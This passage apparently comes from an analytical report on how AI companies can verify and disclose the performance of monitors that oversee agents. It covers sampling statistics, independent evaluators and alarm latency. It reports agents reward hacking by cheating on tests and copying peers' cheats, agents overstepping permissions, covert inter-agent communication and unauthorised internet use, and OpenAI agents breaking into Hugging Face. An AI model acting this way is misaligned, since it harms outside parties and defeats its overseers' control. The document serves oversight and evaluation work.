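The objection that disclosure helps agents evade monitoring is much weaker for an end-to-end rate. An agent that learns that a company catches 69% of planted attacks still doesn't know which ones it misses. A company can fix a gap before describing it, or show more sensitive details only to evaluators. SOC 2 reports already work similarly. The full report goes to customers and others who know the system, and a company can get a shorter version, called SOC 3, to publish.

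Charnock and colleagues compare four options: publishing nothing, announcing only that a review took place, publishing a summary and publishing a detailed report. They warn that a bare announcement could create a false sense of security. They recommend publishing detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction matters to their conclusions.

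Companies also worry about lawsuits and their reputations. In 2020 an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. As long as reviews are voluntary, a company can avoid these risks by refusing one. That is an argument for compulsory reviews, but the risks also explain why some companies may want to keep reviews short and private.

### Who grants the access

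Evaluators depend on the company they are evaluating for access, which can weaken their work. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The visit grew from two planned days to six, and the AI analysis cost about $400,000. The agreement allowed OpenAI to redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms.

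The usual answer is to let evaluators describe these limits publicly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They will have the right to explain the conditions and limitations of their work. Readers can then give the findings less weight where access was poor. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, which may help it understand OpenAI's systems but could make it less willing to criticise.

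A company that gives evaluators access doesn't always get a favorable review. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, using non-public material that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, and METR published its view that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. But the public can't learn from a review that a company never agreed to, and Charnock and colleagues note that companies may be readier to invite evaluators when they expect good results.

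Companies in other industries have less choice about outside checks. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant, and some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An Illinois law passed in 2026 will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but they will still choose the auditor.

### Checklists and judgement

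Requiring companies to report figures can encourage them to improve the figures and neglect the monitoring. A company that must report how many planted attacks reach a reviewer can raise the number by planting attacks that are easier to detect. An evaluator with a fixed list of tests and a deadline may also ignore an unexpected problem, because following it up would delay the report.

A list alone would probably not have been enough in METR's pilot. The evaluator explored the live system and found a weakness in how Anthropic's system decided which traffic came from Claude Code. METR called this weakness "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. ISA 200 also requires auditors to use professional judgement and to stay alert for evidence that contradicts what managers tell them. Figures still help outsiders compare one quarter with the next, but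 somebody has to judge whether the tests behind them were any good.

Deciding whether a limited statement has the right limits also takes judgement. OpenAI's March claim to monitor 99.9% of its traffic applied to internal coding agents. The Hugging Face incident arose in cybersecurity evaluations, which OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover. The incident therefore doesn't refute the claim, but the claim gave no assurance about the activity that caused the harm. An auditor could have confirmed the 99.9% figure without asking about the evaluations. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

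## How many runs must be checked to support a stated rate

A company that states a failure or detection rate has usually measured it on a sample of runs, and the sample size limits what the company can claim. When failures are rare, the company often needs a far larger sample than people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share *p* of all runs contain the target behaviour and reviewers check *n* runs picked at random. Each checked run has a probability of 1 − *p* of not containing the behaviour, so the probability that none of the *n* runs contain it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

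If the reviewers find no failures, the company can't conclude that *p* is zero. But it can work out how high *p* could be before a clean sample became unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the equation is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. With no failures in 3,000 runs, it is about 0.1%.

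The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one sample in twenty would be clean. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound. That chance would also depend on what we had reason to believe before checking.

To claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs contain the target behaviour, a company needs to check about 300,000 runs and find no instances of it. At five minutes a run, this would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for 13 people. A company with a million runs a month could meet this standard and still have up to ten failures every month. If the reviewers find one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs checked, so the company would need to check about 470,000 runs to support the same claim.

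The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports that reviewers miss some. Two people separately labelled the same 80 test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One flagged 15 conversations as defective and the other flagged 9, but both flagged only 8 of the same conversations. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. If reviewers recognise only a share *r* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *r*). If *r* is 60%, the company would need 500,000 clean runs instead of 300,000.

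### How many planted tests a detection rate needs

The same equation works for detection rates if *n* is the number of planted tests and *p* is the share the monitor misses. If a monitor catches 59 out of 59, the company can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of such tests, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The monitor has to catch 299 out of 299 to support a claim of "at least 99%" with the same confidence.

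| Claim, with 95% confidence | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Catches at least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Catches at least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Catches at least 99% | 299 | 473 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good monitor can easily fail a test of that size. A monitor that catches 99% of tests has only a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row. A company that expects an occasional miss should plan a larger test from the start.

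A perfect score on a small test means much less if the company repeated the test and left out its earlier attempts. Suppose a monitor catches 94% of tests, so the claim of "at least 95%" is false. It has a 2.6% chance of catching all 59 in a set of 59. If the company tries 20 fresh sets of 59, the chance of at least one perfect score is 41%.

All of these numbers apply to failures like the planted ones, and real failures may be harder to catch.

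### What auditors do with 60 items

Auditors have used this arithmetic for decades. To estimate how often a company's staff departed from a procedure, they check a sample of transactions and count the deviations. An early guide from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, calls this attributes sampling. Each deviation counts equally, however much money was involved.

The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, gives an example in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. If an auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5% and finds no deviations in 60 items, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* gives the upper limits behind this advice. For a sample of 60, the limit is 4.9% with no deviations,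 7.7% with one and 10.2% with two. For a sample of 300 with no deviations, it is 1.0%, as the rule of three predicts.

Auditors use discovery sampling when they expect to find no deviations. According to AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition*, they choose the lowest error rate they would consider unacceptable, and if the sample contains no errors, they assume the true rate is below it. A company that believes its agents never steal data likewise expects to find no cases.

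An auditor may tolerate a 5% deviation rate because most deviations do no harm. For example, a payment without a signature may still be a proper payment. At that rate, a sample of 60 is enough to support a statement that the monitor scored at least 95% of runs on time. But the same sample is almost useless for detecting a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, because 60 random runs would include no such failure 99.94% of the time.

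Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who can't check a selected item should ordinarily count it as a deviation. A company that applied this rule to agents would count a run with a lost log as a failure. In a sample of 60 runs with no other failures, one lost log would raise the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

### Checking the runs that raised no alarm

Reviewing alarms can't show how many failures the monitor missed, so reviewers have to sample the runs that raised no alarm. Auditors have a similar problem with incomplete accounts. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can't find omitted transactions by sampling the recorded ones and has to sample from a source that includes them.

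In an extreme case, the ordering agent's automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, so there were no alarms to review. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues apply the rule of three here too. Because the gate caught none of the 23 defects, its detection rate is at most about 13%, with 95% confidence.

Suppose that in one month a company confirms nine alarms as real, and a million other runs raise no alarm. Reviewers check 3,000 of these unflagged runs at random and find no missed failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate among the unflagged runs could still be as high as 0.1%, which is about 1,000 missed failures. The company therefore can't claim that its monitor caught nine out of nine failures, because it may have caught only 9 of 1,009, or 0.9%.

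| Unflagged runs checked, all harmless | Missed cases still possible | Lowest detection rate consistent with the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 30,000 | 98 | 8% |
| 300,000 | 8 | 53% |

The last two rows are slightly better than 3/*n* because the reviewers have read a noticeable part of the million runs. Even so, they would have to read about 776,000 runs to support a claim of 90%.

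If the reviewers found just one missed failure among the 3,000, the best estimate would be 333 missed failures in the million, and the estimated detection rate would fall from 100% to 2.6%.

### Looking harder where misses are likely

A company can use its reviewers' time better through stratified sampling, dividing the unflagged runs into groups and sampling the riskier groups more heavily. The monitor's score is a natural way to form the groups, since a run that almost raised an alarm is more likely to be a missed failure than one with a score near zero.

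Suppose the monitor missed 100 cases in the million unflagged runs, and 80 of them are among the 10,000 runs with scores just below the threshold. A simple random sample of 3,000 unflagged runs has about a 74% chance of containing none of the 100. If the reviewers instead check 2,000 of those 10,000 runs and 1,000 of the others, they can expect to find about 16.

They must then estimate each group separately. Sixteen failures in 2,000 high-scoring runs is a rate of 0.8%, or 80 failures in the whole group of 10,000. Finding no failures in the other 1,000 runs checked gives an estimate of zero for the rest. Pooling the two samples would give 16 failures in 3,000 runs, which implies more than 5,000 missed cases. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors to project the errors in each group separately and add up the results.

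This sample is very useful for disproving a claimed detection rate. Sixteen failures among 2,000 high-scoring runs imply, with 95% confidence, at least 50 missed cases. If the company confirmed nine alarms that month, its detection rate was at most 9 in 59, or about 15%.

But the same sample is worse at supporting a claim. The reviewers checked only 1,000 of the 990,000 low-scoring runs, so by the rule of three they could have missed almost 3,000 cases there, compared with about 1,000 if they had drawn a simple random sample of 3,000 and found nothing. A monitor gives low scores to the kinds of failure it doesn't recognise, so those failures end up where the reviewers check the smallest share of runs. A company that wants both a good search and a good bound needs two samples.

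A company may also want to read some groups of runs in full. Auditors do this for items that are important enough on their own, such as a few very large payments. The company could do the same for runs in which an agent had permission to delete a production database.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Since people can't read hundreds of thousands of runs, many companies will have a language model do it. The model will miss some failures and flag some harmless runs, so its failure count will be wrong. A formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests can correct the count.

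Let *a* be the share of runs that the judge flags. With *b*, *d* and *f* standing for the base rate, detection rate and false alarm rate, as in the formula for precision,

*a* = *b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

In the invented table at the start, a monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% flagged 65 of 1,000 runs, or 6.5%. The formula gives (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), which is 2%, the true base rate in that table.

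*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the formula fails when *d* equals *f*, because a judge that flags good and bad runs equally often provides no information. When the gap between *d* and *f* is small, the correction becomes unstable and the confidence interval can widen sharply, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

The rate of rare failures is also hard to estimate, even with a good judge. Suppose a judge flags 1.1% of a large random sample, and the company has measured a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The estimated base rate of failures is 0.1/79, or about 0.13%. But if the 1% came from ten false alarms on 1,000 harmless runs, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%. With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the estimated base rate would be 0.75%, and with anything above 1.1% it would be negative.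 The uncertainty about the false alarm rate is much larger than the base rate the company wants to measure.

A company therefore has to include the uncertainty in *d* and *f* when it reports a corrected rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that does this and a way to divide the labelling work to make it narrower. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly, and several common alternatives treat *d* and *f* as known exactly.

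People can remove most false alarms by reading the runs the judge flags. The formula then reduces to the share of confirmed failures divided by *d*, much as a company can divide its confirmed cases by its end-to-end rate. The company still needs labelled failures to measure *d*.

No correction helps if the judge flags nothing, as Zhang and colleagues found with the ordering agent's gate. The cause was partly a design error. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the gate noted suspected bugs in 125, but nobody had connected these notes to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule.

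### When runs are not independent

The bounds so far treat each checked run as a separate piece of evidence. If agents share code, messages or memory, one agent's failure may cause others, so 1,000 of their runs may provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent runs.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems in which they could pass one faulty test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

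Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over several rounds and could see six neighbours' latest code. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If a company had checked only these runs, the rule of three would have put the cheating rate below 0.1%. But the runs were similar because they shared a task, so they provided little evidence about other tasks.

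Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 if two runs from the same group are no more alike than two runs from different groups, and 1 if all the runs in a group have the same result. Suppose each run counts as 1 if it is bad and 0 if it is harmless, and the variance of this count is *v*. For *m* independent runs, the variance of the total is *m* × *v*. If the runs are correlated, each of the *m* × (*m* − 1) ordered pairs adds *ρ* × *v*, so the variance grows by a factor of

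1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

This factor is called the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the number of independent runs that would provide about as much evidence. For groups of 256 agents and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 26.5, so 10,000 runs provide about as much evidence as 377 independent runs.

| *ρ* | Equivalent independent runs | Bound on the failure rate if all 10,000 are clean |
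|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 2,817 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 377 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 39 | 7% |

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true value will differ between systems. Vaid's networks all used the same OpenAI model, and each had a planted cheater. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But the table shows that even a small correlation matters when the groups are large.

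If the company picks runs at random from a complete list of last month's runs, the rule of three still holds for that month, no matter how the failures cluster. The design effect matters when reviewers read whole groups, or when the company uses a few groups to predict what other groups will do. Reading one run from each of 377 unrelated groups would provide about as much evidence as reading all 10,000 runs from 39 groups.

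Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a published test of Claude Code, using 72 attacks in which text from a website or tool tries to hijack the agent. Trajectory Labs tried each attack ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the true success rate would be 0.4%. If all ten attempts at the same attack always had the same result, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the bound would be 4.1%. The right figure for attacks of this kind is somewhere in between.

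### Intervals for auto mode

Anthropic publishes both error rates and sample sizes for auto mode, so readers can calculate how precise the rates are. The table gives exact binomial confidence intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true rate if the cases are independent and randomly sampled. The first three rows come from the company's account of how it built the feature, and the last from its later trial with paid testers.

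| What Anthropic measured | Cases | Reported rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on employees' actions | 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Misses on real oversteps | 52 | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| Misses on invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Misses on dangerous commands in the trial | 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |

The false alarm rate is known precisely, but the miss rate on real oversteps, which matters most for safety, is not. Auto mode may miss anywhere from one in twelve real oversteps to almost one in three. It caught 83% of these 52 cases, which supports a minimum detection rate of about 71% with 95% confidence. Anthropic would need about 600 real oversteps to estimate the miss rate to within three percentage points either way. It says the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody then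 has to capture and label it.

The count of nine misses is also inferred from the 17%. For the fast filter alone, Anthropic reports a miss rate of 6.6% on the same set, which no whole number of misses out of 52 can produce, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several passes over the cases, because the monitor's answers can vary.

The intervals for real oversteps and invented leaks don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 17% and 5.7%. A company that published only the larger, more precise test would make its monitor look much better.

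A confidence interval accounts only for the error that comes from random sampling. The AICPA guide calls all other risk nonsampling risk and says that no sampling method can measure it. For auto mode, nonsampling risk includes kinds of overstep absent from the 52 cases. Even in a random sample of 52 oversteps, a kind that makes up 2% of all oversteps would have a 35% chance of not appearing.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases that such a set could easily lack. In one, a user asked Claude Code to deploy a project with a particular tool, which also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database command the user had requested also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed both because each command was exactly what the user had asked for, and the damage came from what the program did when it ran.

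Companies sometimes report a rate without a sample size. Apollo Research attacked auto mode with invented examples, and Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the monitor, but doesn't say how many attacks there were. A fall of that size would be clear evidence of improvement with 1,000 attacks, but could easily be luck with 100.

### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

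Engineers faced the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* how anyone could show that a program met that requirement.

They considered the best possible test result, in which a program runs for *t*₀ hours without failing. An observer who had no prior opinion about the failure rate should then believe that the program will survive another *t* hours with probability

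*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. If the same reasoning applies to agents, a company that has checked 300,000 clean runs should put the chance of at least one failure in the next million at 77%.

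Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. An engineer testing 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

Agent companies have an advantage because they can complete a million runs in a month, but someone or something still has to decide whether each run was harmless. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they similarly wrote that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that judged the results.

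A company's record of building similar systems that worked well can add to the evidence from tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much it adds. If *n* earlier products all met the requirement and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product falls short. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. An observer who starts out very confident in the system can end up very confident, but the test will have contributed very little to that confidence.

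Engineers can also design a system so that less depends on testing. *Design for Validation* argues that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. A spending cap at a gate follows this principle, and engineers may even be able to prove that a simple gate follows its rule. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such proofs are useful, but a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 2011 they added that such evidence raises the probability that a program has no faults at all, but doesn't establish a particular failure rate. Freedom from faults seems a reasonable hope for a few lines of code that add up payments, and much less so for a language model that judges intentions.

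Combining several systems adds less than it seems to, because their errors overlap, as the errors of auto mode and the paid testers did. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in separately written programs. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

The remaining option is to extrapolate from less serious events, which are more common. Suppose a company rates the severity of 100,000 runs and finds 1,000 at level 2 or above, 100 at level 3 or above and 10 at level 4 or above. The count falls tenfold with each level, so the company might predict one run in 100,000 at level 5 or above and one in a million at level 6 or above, without having seen a run at either level.

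Extrapolating from mild failures to severe ones works only if the pattern continues beyond the data. It may continue if the worst failures are more extreme versions of the mild ones, as when an overeager agent deletes more than it should. But extrapolation gives no warning of a failure with a separate cause. Littlewood and Strigini thought software was especially unsuited to such reasoning, because a program can work perfectly under heavy load and then fail on one unusual combination of inputs.

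Butler and Finelli tried a different extrapolation on six real programs. They plotted how each program's failure rate fell as engineers removed bugs, then extended the line to the failure rate that aircraft require. By this estimate, engineers would have to remove 9 bugs from one program and 58 from another. Even if the estimate was right, finding the last of these bugs would have taken at least 45,000 years of testing for each program.

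In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required, and that it moves as methods improve. They denied having set a fixed numerical limit. When a requirement is beyond the limit, they saw a choice between using the system with limited confidence, not using it, and openly accepting a less strict requirement, at least at first. They regarded the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence can't settle.

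## Whether an alarm can come before the harm

A company can know its monitor's detection rate without knowing whether the alarms come early enough to prevent harm. "Real-time monitoring" may mean only that software scores each step within a second. A customer is likely to take it to mean that somebody can stop the agent before it does damage, but that also depends on what happens after the score and how fast the damage occurs.

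### The parts of the delay

After an agent takes a bad action, software must log it, and the record must wait in a queue before the monitor scores it. If the score is high, more software checks and ranks the alarm, a person decides what to do, and someone stops the agent. The table gives invented times for these steps at one company on an ordinary afternoon and on a busy night with no reviewer on duty.

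| Stage | Ordinary afternoon | Busy night |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | 5 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Queueing | 10 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Scoring | 15 seconds | 1 minute |
| Triage | 2.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Human decision | 12 minutes | 8 hours |
| Response | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 20 minutes | 9 hours |

Scoring takes 15 seconds of the 20 minutes, so a faster monitor would hardly help this company. Hiring a night reviewer would help much more.

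The alarm prevents the harm only if this total delay is shorter than the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the point where nobody can undo the damage. An agent that calls a tool every ten seconds makes 120 calls in 20 minutes, and deleting a shared branch takes only one. Copying a large database may take hours, which leaves time to step in. A company can also gain time by making harm slower or reversible. If it keeps deleted files for a week and holds large payments for a day, even a nine-hour delay may be short enough.

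Suppose that this company handles 90% of its alarms in 20 minutes and the other 10% in nine hours. If a certain kind of harm takes two hours, the company will be too late for one alarm in ten. The average time hides this, because it is only 72 minutes. The 95th percentile, the time within which the company handles 95% of alarms, shows it, because it is nine hours. A claim about speed should therefore give a high percentile.

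It should also say when the company starts measuring the delay. If the company starts when a reviewer opens the alarm, the ordinary measured delay falls from 20 minutes to at most 17. On the busy night it might fall from nine hours to about 20 minutes, because nearly all of the eight hours passed before anyone opened the alarm. OpenAI's March figure of 30 minutes left out the decision and the response.

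### Catching a bad action within a run

Monitors that examine a run as it happens have to raise the alarm while there is still harm to prevent. In tests on mathematics problems, Schirmer and colleagues also measured how far into an answer each correct alarm came. The two monitors with a simple threshold flagged wrong answers after about half of the steps, on average. The two versions of e-valuator tended to catch more wrong answers, but much later.

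An alarm halfway through is early enough for a mathematics problem, because a wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it. But an agent can do harm at any step. If the alarm always comes at step 20 of a 40-step run, and the harmful action is equally likely at any step, the alarm will be too late about half the time.

The measure also starts at the beginning of the answer rather than at the first mistake, so it doesn't show how quickly the monitors reacted. It covers only the wrong answers they caught.

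A monitor can look much faster than it is if its average delay leaves out the cases it missed. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested monitors that read a language model's answer token by token and try to detect when the model starts making things up. In the cases they caught, the best monitors raised the alarm 11 to 13 tokens after that point, but every monitor missed more than two thirds of the cases. Including the misses raised the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. The threshold was loose, allowing a false alarm about once every 100 accurate tokens. Answers in the test had about 120 tokens, so a typical accurate answer would have set off roughly one false alarm.

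Monitors often have little time to catch an agent's failure. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) presents a monitor that learns what healthy runs look like and takes less than a millisecond per step. Dubey tested it on 1,882 agent runs that other researchers had collected, of which 771 had failed. In 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of the first sign of failure, and the monitor caught none of these. Fewer than 7% of the failures continued for nine or more steps after the first sign, and it caught about half of those. The alarm threshold was meant to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy runs. At that threshold, the monitor caught 4.8% of all failures, no better than flagging 5% of runs at random.

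Simple checks for one precise error can react almost at once. One of Dubey's checks tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can produce. It raised no false alarms on 1,825 healthy runs, and 215 of its 218 correct alarms came within one step of the fault. But it caught only 46% of corrupted results and 44% of cases where the agent got stuck in a loop, and none of the other kinds of failure that Dubey planted.

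A company can also let the agent keep working while a language model checks its recent steps. This saves time, but *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, warns that a serious mistake may grow into an unrecoverable failure before the check finishes.

### Noticing that failures have become more common

A company also needs to know whether its agents have started to fail more often, for example after an update. One run can't show this, however fast the monitor is. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that companies should score each completed interaction and watch the scores for a lasting change. After an alarm, the company could audit the system, suspend a feature or switch to a fallback.

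The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose that 0.1% of runs normally contain the target behaviour, and the company wants to know if this rises to 0.3%. Assume for now that it learns without error whether each run was bad. It keeps a running score that starts at zero and updates it after every run:

1. If the run was bad, the company adds ln(0.003/0.001), or about 1.10, because a bad run is three times as likely at the higher rate.
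2. If the run was harmless, it subtracts ln(0.999/0.997), or about 0.002, because a harmless run is slightly more likely at the normal rate.
3. If the score is now below zero, the company resets it to zero.
4. If the score has reached a chosen threshold, the company raises an alarm.

At the normal rate, 1,000 runs contain about one bad run, so without resets the score would fall by about 0.9. At the higher rate they contain about three, and the score rises by about 1.3.

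Apart from the reset, this is the same bet the imaginary gambler made during a run, with the score as the logarithm of the gambler's money. Without the reset, 100,000 normal runs would lower the score to about −90. If the rate then rose, it would take another 70,000 runs just to bring the score back to zero.

Because of the reset, CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, just as a gambler who gets a fresh dollar after every loss will eventually reach any target. The company can therefore choose the average number of runs between false alarms, but it can't promise to limit the chance of ever having one to 5%.

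In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how quickly any method can detect a change for a given number of runs between false alarms. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, write that much of Lorden's early work on the subject came from collaborations with researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden's measure is the average delay in the worst case. As *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains, this means the worst moment for the change to happen and the worst possible data before it. For CUSUM, the worst case is a score of zero when the rate rises. When false alarms are very rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly

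ln(average runs between false alarms) / information per run

The information per run, here about 0.0013, is the average amount that one run adds to the score after the rate has risen. The formula appears, for example, in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026). In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay at any false alarm limit, not only when false alarms are very rare (*Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions*, 2024).

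Suppose the company accepts one false alarm per million runs. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and dividing this by the information per run gives about 10,600 runs. A company with 10,000 runs a day would take about a day to reach that number, and one with 100 a day would take over three months.

In this example the formula overstates the delay. Only bad runs raise the score, so a million normal runs offer only about 1,000 chances of a false alarm. The company can therefore set a lower threshold than the formula assumes. A fuller calculation gives a delay of about 4,500 runs. By Moustakides' result, no other method has a shorter worst-case average delay.

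Both figures apply only if the company knows which runs were bad. If it just counts its monitor's alarms, false alarms hide much of the change. With a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, tripling the number of bad runs raises the share of runs with an alarm only from 1.08% to 1.24%.

| What the company counts | Delay in runs | Bad runs in that time | At 10,000 runs a day | At 100 runs a day |
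|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs, by the simple formula | 10,600 | 32 | 1 day | 3.5 months |
| Bad runs, by the fuller calculation | 4,500 | 13 | 11 hours | 6 weeks |
| Monitor alarms, by the fuller calculation | 33,000 | 100 | 3 days | 11 months |

A company with little traffic can't notice a moderate rise quickly, however good its software is. It can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. At 100 runs a day, one false alarm per million runs means one every 27 years, which is stricter than such a company needs. If it accepts one per 10,000 runs, or about one every 100 days, the delay falls from 4,500 runs (45 days) to roughly 1,200 (12 days).

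The company also has to decide in advance how large a rise it wants to detect. With the settings above, the score tends to climb only if the true rate exceeds about 0.18%. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, the score will still tend to fall, and the company may not get an alarm for a very long time. It could run a second CUSUM set to detect smaller rises, but it would be slower.

These calculations also treat runs as independent. If one agent's failure causes others, as in Vaid's networks of agents that copied each other's cheating, bad runs come in bursts. A burst can push the score over the threshold even when the long-run rate hasn't changed, though the company would probably want to know about the burst anyway.

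### Delay when reviewers check a sample

Checking only a sample of runs adds another delay. Suppose a company examines a random 5% of its runs and catches 80% of the bad runs it examines. Each bad run then has a 4% chance of being caught, so on average 24 bad runs go undetected before the first is caught.

The first catch can take much longer than the average of 25 bad runs. Half the time, the company catches one by the 17th bad run, but about one time in twenty it misses all of the first 73. If one run in 1,000 is bad, 25 bad runs take two and a half days at 10,000 runs a day, and eight months at 100 a day. Drawing the sample only once a week adds another three or four days, on average, before reviewers see the bad run they catch.

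If the company examined every run with the same detection rate, the first catch would come after 1.25 bad runs on average. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop a failure unless the failure keeps recurring and each instance does little damage.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report gives the dates below for the break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents in July 2026. Times are in UTC.

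| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees signs that agents are communicating with each other and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advise that it doesn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage and another alert, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
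| July 7 | The evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| July 19, 12:03 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the evaluation runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity with the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
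| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers most of the break-in but none of the earlier warnings.

The monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, two weeks before agents compromised Hugging Face, and the people who investigated it correctly identified the source. The monitoring worked, but the decision about how to respond was wrong. That decision was harder to get right at the time than it looks now, because a test of hacking skills is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff had rightly dismissed.

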